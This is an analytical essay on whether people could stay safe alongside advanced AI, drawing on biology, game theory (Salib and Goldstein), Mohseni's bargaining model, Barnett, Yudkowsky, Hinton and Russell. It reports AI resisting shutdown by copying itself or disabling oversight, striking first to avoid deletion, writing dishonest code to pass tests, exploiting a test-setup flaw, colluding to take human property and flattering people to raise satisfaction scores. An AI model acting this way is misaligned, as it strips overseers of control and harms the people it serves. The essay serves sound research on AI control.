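Merging doesn't end such conflicts. Richards and Moran (2024), in *Symbiosis*, note that even in long-established unions, each partner often evolves in ways that harm the other. In most flowering plants, for instance, mitochondria reach the next generation through seeds but not pollen. Some mitochondria carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen, and some plants have evolved genes that restore it. People and AI could have similar conflicts after a merger, when neither could leave.

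### Would being inseparable protect people?

Hochberg is fairly optimistic about mergers. He says that many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy" but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. Rainey's warning about mitochondria and Keeling and McCutcheon's doubts support the bleaker view that inseparability keeps the weaker partner alive but fixes terms that suit the stronger one. These views are compatible, because a cell can be very stable while one of its parts has almost no control over what it does. Evidence from biology and farming suggests that inseparability protects the weaker partner's existence only while the stronger partner cannot replace it, and does little to secure good terms.

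Mitochondria are the strongest evidence that such protection can last, but Monocercomonoides, a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts, appears to have lost them. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* describes a search of its genome that found no mitochondrial proteins. The organism lives where there is little oxygen, so mitochondria would have been of little use to it for energy, but its ancestors' mitochondria probably still built the iron-sulphur clusters that many proteins need.

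*Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* concludes that these ancestors acquired bacterial genes for that job, probably before they lost their mitochondria. The evidence is a close relative that has both the bacterial genes and a shrunken mitochondrion. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* found that other related species also lack mitochondria, which dates the loss to at least 100 million years ago, and the lineage has thrived since.

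Such complete losses are extremely rare. The gut parasite Giardia also lives with little oxygen, but it has kept tiny remnants of its mitochondria, which still make iron–sulphur clusters. If AI came to need people only for a few tasks, it might likewise have a reason to keep some people, but not many.

Horses lost their place in the American economy within a lifetime. In the autumn of 1872, horse flu spread across the country and halted much of its transport. When fire broke out in Boston that November, men had to pull the fire engines. American farms still had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960. Over the same period, the number of tractors rose from roughly 25,000 to 4.7 million.

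The country now has between six and seven million horses, mostly kept for pleasure, far fewer than it once kept for work. Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them, vote, and see the change coming. Those advantages could protect people, but they don't come from being needed.

A more hopeful comparison, the "parable of the bees", imagines bees 12,000 years ago worrying that humans will one day wipe them out. Their worry would have been exaggerated, because humans benefit from pollination and so have a reason to look after bees. An AI might find people worth looking after for similar reasons, even if its goals differed from theirs.

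But humans mainly look after the bees they use. American beekeepers maintain more than two million honeybee colonies, while the United States listed the rusty patched bumblebee, a wild species, as endangered in 2017. Even among honeybees, being useful doesn't protect every colony. Beekeepers have lost roughly 40% of their colonies in a typical recent year, and they replace them largely by splitting the survivors. An AI that needed a human workforce could treat individual people as replaceable in the same way.

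Domesticated animals that depend equally on people can live on very different terms. Chickens are an evolutionary success, with more than 20 billion alive at any time, but farmers kill most of those raised for meat at a few weeks old. Many pet dogs live comfortably into old age. A dog's owner usually cares how the dog's life goes, while a farmer may need only the chicken's meat.

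## Could law and institutions hold the arrangement in place?

Laws against cruelty protect a dog even from an owner who doesn't care about it. But people write and enforce those laws, which allow most of what happens to chickens on factory farms. If AI becomes the stronger partner, people will need it to have its own reasons to uphold the law. It might profit from trading with people under contracts, or AI systems might need the law to settle disputes among themselves.

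### Why both sides might attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), a law review article by a legal scholar and a philosopher, considers AI that has its own goals, reasons strategically and is roughly as capable as people. At present, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at any time. The company would often want to, because a system that shares 40% of its goals is worth much less to it than a replacement that shares 80%. The AI can't achieve its own goals if the company deletes it, so it has a reason to strike first. Threats of punishment do little to deter it, because it already expects the worst that people can do.

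Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between people and AI as a game in which each side can either ignore the other or attack it by trying to disempower it permanently. Switching the AI off, retraining it and controlling it completely all count as attacks by people. Each cell of the table lists people's payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
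| People ignore the AI | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If the AI leaves people alone, they get 5,000 by attacking it and 3,000 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for people whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It would disappear if a lone attacker got less than 3,000, for example because the two economies were so entangled that any war would ruin both. Each side would then prefer peace as long as it trusted the other not to attack.

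A treaty not to attack wouldn't help, because the loser of a war would have no court left in which to sue the winner. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a ban on deleting AI systems would be enough. Under such a law, people could still make an AI work for them. In one version of their game, the AI gets 1,500 by obeying and people get 3,500, so both do better than in a war. But this works only if the AI gets more than the 1,000 it could win by fighting, and people get more than the 3,000 they would have by leaving it alone. If taking over a passive opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there wouldn't be enough to satisfy both. People would also have to give something up to treat the AI better, so the AI would doubt that they would keep doing so.

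### Making trade worth more than war

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them, as companies already can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A court can enforce a bargain of this size, and each bargain leaves both sides better off. In their model, every round of trade gives each side 3 units, so after 1,667 rounds each has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

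This calculation assumes that an attacker loses everything it has earned from trade. But an AI that had traded for 1,600 rounds could keep much of what it had earned and then attack to get more. Its decision at any moment should depend on how much future trade is worth.

The calculation also treats a unit earned in ten years as equal to a unit earned today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally mean more rounds were needed, but if the discount is too large, no number of rounds is enough. If each round is worth a fraction d of the one before, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − d), which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. The AI would then have to value a unit a year from now at more than 80% of a unit today with one round a day, or 97% with one round a week.

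The fraction d must also account for the risk that trade will stop. If there were a one in 1,000 chance of that after each round, the AI would do better to attack, even if it were perfectly patient. An AI that expected robots to replace human workers within a few years would have far less future trade to protect. As it grew stronger, it would probably also gain more from attacking, which brings back the commitment problem.

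Even if trade is worth more than war, each side may attack because it fears that the other will. The table uses the payoffs above to show how confident the AI would have to be that people will keep the peace.

| Value of continued trade to the AI | Confidence it needs in people |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 5,500 | 67% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

Law could help create this confidence. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, when AI is still weak enough for people to exploit safely. Giving up the profit from exploiting it would be a convincing sign that people meant to trade.

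They also cite evidence that commerce encourages peace between groups of people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence that people who profit from peace are more willing to keep it. It is weaker evidence about AIs, because they might be able to replace their human trading partners with machines, an option that neither Hindus nor Muslims had.

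The rights could be dangerous too, since an AI could spend its earnings on chips, weapons or political influence until it had nothing to fear from people. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to them. An AI might have to report what it used its computing power for, get human approval before improving itself, and avoid learning certain jobs that people still do better. It would have no right to copy itself freely or to keep its activities private. An AI with property would have something to lose, so a court could fine it in proportion to its offence.

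Salib and Goldstein exclude from their argument any AI so powerful that it needs nothing from people and risks nothing by attacking them. They write that if the first AIs considered for rights are that powerful, "We are dead either way." Like Smith, they think comparative advantage could delay this point for a long time, unless the AI is short of something that people also need, such as energy.

The proposal is also designed to secure peace, which isn't the same as mutualism, and its payoffs don't include a pre-AI baseline.

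### Living on what people own

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that law could protect people even after they had nothing useful to sell. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes him comparing this to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees don't expect to offer the locals many skills, so they mostly care whether the country will respect their property. They don't need the locals to share their values. Hanson thought people could likewise live comfortably in a rich world of robots if the robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves.

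The shared law would give the robots a selfish reason to leave people alone. If each robot's savings depended on a rule against taking property, robbing people would weaken a rule that all the robots needed. People might not have to own much. In Mohseni's model, a thirtieth of all resources would be enough if AI made resources 30 times as productive. If the law secured that share, people's bargaining power would not matter.

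But retirees have protection besides the law. The officials of their new country have parents and will grow old themselves, and a mistreated retiree can complain to an embassy or go home. People living under AI would have no other country to go to. Property law would also do little for people without much property. People who live on wages today would need a government that taxed the owners of AI, or the AI itself, and shared out the money.

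AI systems could also respect one another's property while making an exception for people's. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated everything they owned. Foreign merchants couldn't recover money they had lent to people the Inquisition imprisoned, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. Hanson's argument predicts this kind of damage to trade, but the damage didn't save the victims, because the king and the nobility could do little to stop the church.

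The AIs' temptation to make an exception to property rights for humans would depend on how much people owned. If ten equally strong AIs each had 9% of the world's wealth and people had the other 10%, each AI could become 11% richer by helping to steal people's wealth and split it equally. If people had only 1%, each AI would become just 1% richer, which might not be worth the risk of starting a wider fight over property. But the AIs might not see that risk, because a rule that protected every owner except humans would be easy to state and follow.

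### Who would enforce the law?

At present, a court can order a bank to freeze an account or send the police to seize a server. Such orders provide leverage only while people can carry them out. Salib and Goldstein accept that neither side can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the courts. An AI that could overthrow a court will obey it only if it gains more by obeying, so the small contracts are no more secure than the peace they are supposed to support. Law can still help millions of people know what to expect from one another and make cooperation much easier to start, but it can't make cooperation worthwhile for an AI that gains nothing from it.

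People who could no longer enforce the law might pay another AI to do it. But an AI strong enough to guard their property would also be strong enough to take it. If it earned 2 units a year for guarding 100, it would need a reason not to take the 100. Fear of other AIs could be a reason, so several guards that watched each other would be safer than one. But the guards could still agree to divide the property, like the ten AIs in the example. A guard that cared about people would be more reliable, but then people would be relying on its alignment rather than on the law.

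The remaining possibility is that AI obeys the law without anyone forcing it to. Salib and Goldstein mention a 2025 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI to want to comply with the law. This would be a kind of alignment, at least as long as the law protected people. It might be easier to achieve than getting AI to care about people, because laws are written down and courts have applied them to an enormous number of cases. An AI can also leave a farmer's land alone without understanding what makes the farmer's life go well.

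A law-abiding AI that didn't care about people could harm them legally. It could outbid them for land and electricity, use loopholes that no legislature had foreseen, or campaign to repeal laws that got in its way. People have had some protection from bad laws because politicians usually have to live under the laws they pass, but an AI that shaped the law might not need clean air or affordable food.

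### How much governance?

Chakraborty proposes "conditional mutualism", in which people and AI benefit each other under institutions that keep the relationship reciprocal and reversible. The model gives society a score:

safety + mutual benefit + reversibility + freedom for AI to develop − conflict

Each part of the score has its own weight. Mutual benefit is greatest when people and AI systems each supply what the other needs. Governance lowers the score for changes that would be hard to undo. In the equations, society moves in whichever direction raises the score fastest.

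In these equations, mutual benefit is a form of feedback, since a gain for people helps AI, which helps people again. Governance, natural limits and the penalty on conflict all dampen it. Chakraborty proves that society will reach the same equilibrium from any starting point if the damping at its weakest exceeds the feedback at its strongest. More governance therefore makes this condition easier to meet, while more mutual benefit makes it harder. With only one variable, for example, any disturbance would die away if there were 3 units of damping and 2 of feedback. If there were only 1 unit of damping, a small disturbance could grow, and society could end up in either of two very different states.

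Chakraborty also simulated a simpler version that tracks human wellbeing, the level of AI development, the strength of governance and the amount of conflict.

| | Coexistence index | Domination by AI | Conflict | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate governance | 0.99 | 0 | 0.06 | 23 |
| No governance | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 41 |
| Too much governance | 0.35 | 0 | 0.21 | 68 |

AI barely developed under too much governance. Society also took 85 units of time to recover from a shock to governance, compared with less than eight under moderate governance.

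Another simulation covered 1,225 combinations of starting conditions. About 53% led to coexistence, 41% to domination by AI and 7% to a lock-in with little benefit. The outcome depended mainly on how developed AI was at the start. When AI began at a low or moderate level, coexistence usually followed, even if governance was weak at first.

Some of these results follow directly from the assumptions. The coexistence index is high only if AI develops, so strict governance was certain to score poorly for holding AI back, even though it prevented domination completely. A reader who cared only about people's safety might judge it less harshly. The proof assumes that society always moves towards a higher score, so it leaves out the problem in Salib and Goldstein's game, where each side gains by doing something that reduces their combined payoff. The equations also leave out the possibility that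 an AI could deceive an inspector or take over the regulator.

Chakraborty didn't fit the simulations to data. They show that a mutualism can fail even when both sides gain from it, but they aren't evidence that governance would restrain an AI with a reason to evade it.

### Rules that put people in control

An AI company could also publish its own rules for its models that put human control ahead of finishing a task. The models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

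The rule about failing would address a problem seen in Vaid's experiments, where many of the agents wrote dishonest code to pass a faulty test. Under the rule, they should have submitted correct code and let it fail, which would have helped people find the fault. Publishing the rules would also make it harder for the company to excuse a model that resisted shutdown, because everyone could see that the model wasn't supposed to resist.

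But a model won't necessarily follow a rule its developer has written. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which older models, including versions of Claude and GPT-4, learned they were about to be replaced by systems with different goals. Some tried to disable their oversight mechanisms or copy themselves to another server. A code can specify what developers should train and test for, but they still have to make the training work.

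A code like this and the proposal for AI rights also deal with shutdown in opposite ways. The company would want models that don't resist being shut down. Salib and Goldstein assume that an AI will have goals that shutdown would frustrate, and try to make peace worth more to it than fighting. Models that the company had trained successfully would have no reason to attack in order to stay on. But if the training failed and nobody noticed, the company would be insisting on the power to shut its models down, which is what gives the AI in the game a reason to attack first. It might be possible to combine the two approaches. For example, an AI might accept shutdown more readily if its savings could keep serving its goals afterwards, as a person's savings can through a will.

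Competition could also undermine a code that covers only one company's models. Customers may prefer a rival's model that bends rules to finish a task, at least until it bends a rule they care about. Legislation can reduce this pressure by holding every company to the same minimum standard. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires developers to design systems it classes as high-risk so that a person can override or stop them.

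Even a model that always accepts shutdown protects people only if they can manage without it. A hospital that has dismissed all its radiologists may keep a faulty model running, however clearly the rules put people in charge.

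## What would protect people once AI no longer needs them?

Suppose AI can do everything people do, and people can no longer enforce laws against it. An AI that doesn't care about people would then have nothing to gain by trading with them, so a mutualism based on exchange would be impossible. People could still be safe if they could do the AI enough damage to deter it, if it cared about them, or if it had no use for anything they owned.

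### Threats

People might threaten to cut an AI's power lines or destroy its data centres. In Mohseni's bargaining model, a fully independent AI that doesn't care about people will agree to keep them above their pre-AI baseline only if a breakdown in bargaining would destroy a larger share of its output than the share of resources people need to reach that baseline. If AI has tripled what people can produce with the same resources, they need a third of the resources to reach the baseline, so they would have to be able to destroy more than a third of the AI's output.

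An AI that gives people a third of the resources keeps two thirds of its output, so it does better to share if a conflict would leave it with half, and to refuse if a conflict would leave it with 90%. Any output that still depends on human work counts as part of what the AI would lose in a conflict. An AI with an independence of 0.8 would lose 20% of its output without that work, so people would only have to be able to destroy about another 13% to make sharing the better option.

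Threats tend to weaken as AI grows. Suppose people can destroy 50 units of output. That is half the output of an AI producing 100 units, but only 5% of the output of one producing 1,000. If people need a third of the resources, their threat stops working once the AI's output passes 150. The threat would work for longer if people came to need a smaller share. At an output of 1,000, for example, it would still work if AI had made resources more than 20 times as productive in human hands, because people would then need less than 5% of them.

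A switch that turned off a fixed fraction of all data centres wouldn't weaken in this way. But the AI would have a strong reason to build data centres that the switch couldn't reach, and a more capable AI would be better at building them. Mohseni recommends preserving people's ability to penalise AI while they still have it.

A large enough threat from people would make a good deal possible but wouldn't guarantee one, and the same is true of being needed. An AI that bargained well could still hold people below their baseline.

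Even if the threat works, the relationship is no longer a mutualism. The AI keeps two thirds of the resources but could have had all of them in a world without people, so it gives up the other third only to avoid being harmed. This makes peace less secure than it would be under trade. An AI that trades with people loses something if they disappear, whereas an AI that they threaten would gain by disarming or killing them if it could do so before they acted. Nuclear deterrence shows that peace based on threats can last for decades. But nuclear rivals have usually been able to rebuild their forces as fast as the other side found ways to destroy them, and people might not be able to keep up with an AI.

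### How much would an AI have to care?

Suppose an AI in Mohseni's model has an alignment of α, is fully independent and gets its way in every negotiation. It will give people resources until the loss to itself from giving a little more would exceed the value it places on the benefit to them.

If the AI's capability is κ, giving up a small amount of resources costs it κ units of output for each unit of resources. It gives that loss a weight of 1 − α. The same resources raise the human payoff at a rate u′, which the AI gives a weight of α. People end up above their baseline if the AI still wants to give more when they reach the baseline share, which means

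αu′ > (1 − α)κ, or α > κ / (κ + u′).

The required alignment is therefore capability divided by the sum of capability and the marginal human payoff at the baseline share. The model's human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. At the baseline share, x = 1/s, the slope of this payoff is s/e, or about 0.37s. If s is 3, the slope is about 1.1, so an AI with a capability of 100 needs an alignment of 100/101.1, or about 0.989, and one with a capability of 1,000 needs about 0.999.

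The table shows what happens if AI also makes people's resources more productive.

| AI's capability | Alignment needed if s stays at 3 | If s is the square root of capability | If s equals capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.901 | 0.896 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 0.989 | 0.965 | 0.731 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.731 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.996 | 0.731 |

If human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, the required alignment stays near 0.73, because the AI's sacrifice and the benefit to people grow at the same rate. If human productivity rises more slowly, the required alignment still approaches 1, but later. For it to stay at 0.73 when capability reaches 1,000, people would have to be able to live as well as before AI on a thousandth of all resources.

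An alignment of 0.989 means that the AI counts a unit of human payoff about 91 times as heavily as a unit of its own output. At a capability of 1,000, the AI would have to count human payoff about 906 times as heavily. Different units would change these numbers, but the weight would still have to grow in proportion to capability if s stayed the same.

Better bargaining by people wouldn't help much. Mohseni also derives a minimum that holds however the two sides bargain. With s at 3, that minimum is 0.981 at a capability of 100 and 0.998 at 1,000.

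### Do an AI's goals have a limit?

The claim that alignment must become nearly perfect depends on a premise Mohseni calls insatiable goals. The premise is that as AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to people at their baseline.

An AI trying to find as many prime numbers as possible would fit this premise. Another power station would always help it find more, and the better it became at finding primes, the more primes it would forgo by leaving that power station to people. More resources also help with many other open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

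An AI whose only goal was to keep one hospital running would need only a hospital's worth of resources, and fewer as it became more capable. If the value of an AI's output didn't grow with capability, the required alignment would be about 0.48 when s was 3, however capable the AI became. If the AI had no use for the last third of the resources, the slightest care for people would be enough to make it leave that third to them.

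The results of Mohseni's parameter sweep depend heavily on the premise that the value of output grows with capability. An alignment of 0.9 or more was necessary in 42% of the combinations with that premise and in none without it. In combinations where independence, bargaining power and human losses from a breakdown were all high, the median requirement was 0.984 with the premise and 0.511 without it.

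For the premise to be false, the AI's goal must have a limit, or its returns must diminish fast enough to cancel the growth in capability. For example, an AI might value its second power station only a tenth as much as its first, but if capability then rose tenfold, the second would become as valuable as the first had been.

### Caring about a substitute

An AI may learn to care about something developers can measure, such as how satisfied people say they are, instead of how well their lives are going. Mohseni models this as care for a score that only partly tracks the human payoff. The rest of the score is a constant, so caring about that part does nothing for people.

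With an alignment of 0.99, an AI gives the human payoff 99 times the weight of its own output, which is more than the 91 times required at a capability of 100. But if only half of the score tracks the human payoff, the effective weight falls to 49.5, and people end up below their baseline even though the AI looked aligned enough.

A real score could be worse than this, because the part that doesn't track people's welfare might not be constant. An AI that cared about satisfaction surveys could raise the results by flattering people or making them afraid to complain. It might then spend resources harming the people it was supposed to help.

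### Accepting correction

People may want to be able to correct an AI as well as live comfortably. Mohseni finds that keeping this ability requires some alignment, even if the AI's goals are limited. In his model, an AI that accepts full human control risks being corrected and losing whatever its goal was worth, so it accepts control only if it cares enough about people's wish to have that control.

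Suppose the AI's goal is worth 1 unit, and people place a weight of 0.2 on control and 0.8 on consumption. The AI needs an alignment of at least 0.33 to accept human control if people would correct it 10% of the time, and at least 0.82 if they would correct it 90% of the time. Better oversight therefore requires a more aligned AI, because the AI expects to lose more of its goal's value when people correct it more often. The AI's capability doesn't affect these thresholds.

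The result assumes that nothing people could consume would make up for losing all control, and that a correction makes the AI lose its entire goal. Smaller corrections would be easier for it to accept. Still, people who want only food and comfort would be much easier to satisfy than people who also want to be able to change what the AI does.

### Would an independent AI leave people alone?

Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) proposes legal rights for AI systems. In the discussion below the essay, Barnett argues that AI will have less reason to harm people as people lose influence. He gives the example of hunter-gatherers, who rarely threaten a modern person's goals. If they ran the world's major governments, someone who disliked their policies might have a reason to oppose them, but they don't, so almost nobody has a reason to attack them. Likewise, once people had little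 power, eliminating them might be easier for AI systems but also less useful.

The obvious reply is that people destroy wild animals without regarding them as a threat, simply by clearing forests and putting up buildings. Barnett gives several reasons to expect better treatment for people:

- Unlike animals, people can negotiate and make agreements, which makes it easier to fit them into a society run by AI.
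- AI systems may adopt norms that protect weaker agents, because more advanced systems will one day overtake them too. People have similar reasons to support norms that protect the elderly.
- People may be able to enhance their own abilities, or move their minds onto computers, and so keep a place in the new economy.

These considerations would help most if AI systems had only a mild interest in what people own. People can say what they need, which makes them easier to accommodate but doesn't give the AI a reason to accommodate them. A norm of protecting the weak could cover outdated AI systems and leave people out. Enhancement might save the people who chose it, but perhaps by making them useful again, which would bring back all the problems of depending on trade.

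Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that Barnett relied too much on how people behave. He argued that most people care so much about the opinion of those they respect that they never seriously consider fraud or murder. AI systems without this motive would keep looking for ways around any rule that disadvantaged them, and might agree among themselves to take people's property. Barnett replied that people mostly follow norms because they tend not to gain by breaking them, and that AI systems in similar situations would learn similar habits. This reply works best while people or other AI systems can still penalize breaking the norms.

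Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, disagrees with Barnett and argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that a superintelligence would not leave Earth alone. He was answering the claim that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth's resources. Earth receives only about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost none of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, about the same share of his $170 billion, and argues that Arnault wouldn't give a stranger the money just because he could easily afford it.

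Yudkowsky adds that people couldn't trade their work for the sunlight, because they would have to produce more with it than the superintelligence could. If the superintelligence did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone.

Mohseni's formula supports Yudkowsky if the AI's goals are insatiable. Suppose such an AI expands into space and the total supply of resources grows a billionfold. People then need only a billionth of their former share to live as well as before. But each percentage point of the total is worth a billion times as much to the AI, so the two changes cancel. If the required alignment was 0.989 before, it is still 0.989.

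Barnett and Yudkowsky therefore differ on whether they assume AI will keep wanting more resources, including the ones people use. If it stops wanting more, it will have plenty and lose little by tolerating people, who are unlikely to be in the way. If it keeps wanting more, being powerless won't protect them. Barnett's own comparison partly supports Yudkowsky, because hunter-gatherers lost most of their land to farmers and settlers who wanted it. Governments now protect the territories of some isolated peoples in the Amazon, but loggers and miners still invade them.

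Yudkowsky expects AI to keep seeking more because companies will keep building systems that try harder. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also describes a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's setup, started a new copy of the program and used it to get the answer.

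The test is good evidence that training on hard problems can make an AI persistent, but weaker evidence that it will make one insatiable. The model had only one answer to find, and the task ended when it found it. An AI could work relentlessly to cure one disease and still have no use for all of the Sun's energy.

Yudkowsky's stronger point is that every superintelligence would have to be easygoing for people to be safe in this way. One insatiable system could take the sunlight even if a hundred others didn't want it. The others might stop it to protect their own small shares, but people would then be relying on those systems to win and to defend Earth as well.

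### A mother and her baby

If people can't rely on threats or indifference to protect them, they need AI to care about them, and several researchers have suggested what that care should be like. Geoffrey Hinton's model is a mother's care for her baby, because he knows of no other case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that efforts to keep AI submissive would fail, because AI would be much smarter than people and find ways around their controls. He wanted developers to build in something like maternal instincts instead (Egan, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, 2025).

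The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to make AI care about people as a mother cares about her baby, as Hinton himself acknowledged. Evolution gave mothers a strong attachment to their babies over millions of years, and social pressure reinforces it. Developers have only training methods that reward behaviour, and a model can behave well without caring. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes Hinton as saying that the main concern of AI systems at present is to achieve whatever goal people give them, not human well-being.

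Hinton has also asked whether a protective instinct would last in an AI that could rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). In 2025, he said he thought most caring AI systems wouldn't want to remove the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. A mother who could take a pill to stop loving her child would probably refuse it for the same reason. But an AI might weaken the instinct by accident while improving something else, and if some systems did lose it, they could outgrow the ones that kept it.

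Egan reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called Hinton's framing wrong and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A baby has some influence over its mother, but it doesn't choose where the family lives. If a devoted AI kept people healthy and entertained, they could live far more comfortably than they did before AI while deciding almost nothing for themselves.

### Machines that remain unsure

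In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Stuart Russell called human control essential. He hopes to preserve it with machines that accept correction because they are unsure what people want. In 2017, Russell and three colleagues worked out a version of this argument called the off-switch game.

Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out some old letters. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner would gain 10 units and a 40% chance that she would lose 10. If it goes ahead, her expected gain is 2 units. If it asks first and she gives the right answer 95% of the time, her expected gain is 5.5. The robot therefore does better by asking, unlike the AI in Mohseni's result on correction, which only loses when people correct it.

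The main objection is that the robot loses its reason to ask as it becomes more confident. Once it is more than 95% sure that she wants the letters gone, throwing them out without asking is the better choice by its understanding of her standards. That is harmless if the robot understands her correctly. But if its designers gave it a mistaken idea of what counts as a preference, it could become confidently wrong and stop listening to the person who could correct it.

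A robot that knew a person valued being asked would have another reason to ask. But developers would have to get the robot to recognise that preference and keep giving it weight, which is again an alignment problem.

### Healthy inequality

The AI researcher Richard Ngo expects future beings to differ enormously in power and intelligence. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, he argued that we should therefore aim for "healthy asymmetric" relations, like those between parents and children. This aim is broader than Hinton's because it could also apply between stronger and weaker AI systems, or between enhanced and ordinary people.

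Good parents use their power to help their children manage without them. An AI that followed their example would keep teaching skills to people and let them make decisions, including some bad ones. This would answer part of Li's objection to Hinton.

But children usually grow up to be their parents' equals, while people might remain far weaker than AI forever. Relatives, teachers and courts can also step in when parents are cruel, but nobody might be able to step in against the most powerful AI. Blog of the APA's *Power Corrupts* (2026) argues that the imbalance of power can also make it harder for parents to flourish. That concern is about human psychology and may not apply to AI, but it is a reason not to assume that an unequal relationship is healthy just because the stronger side is loving.
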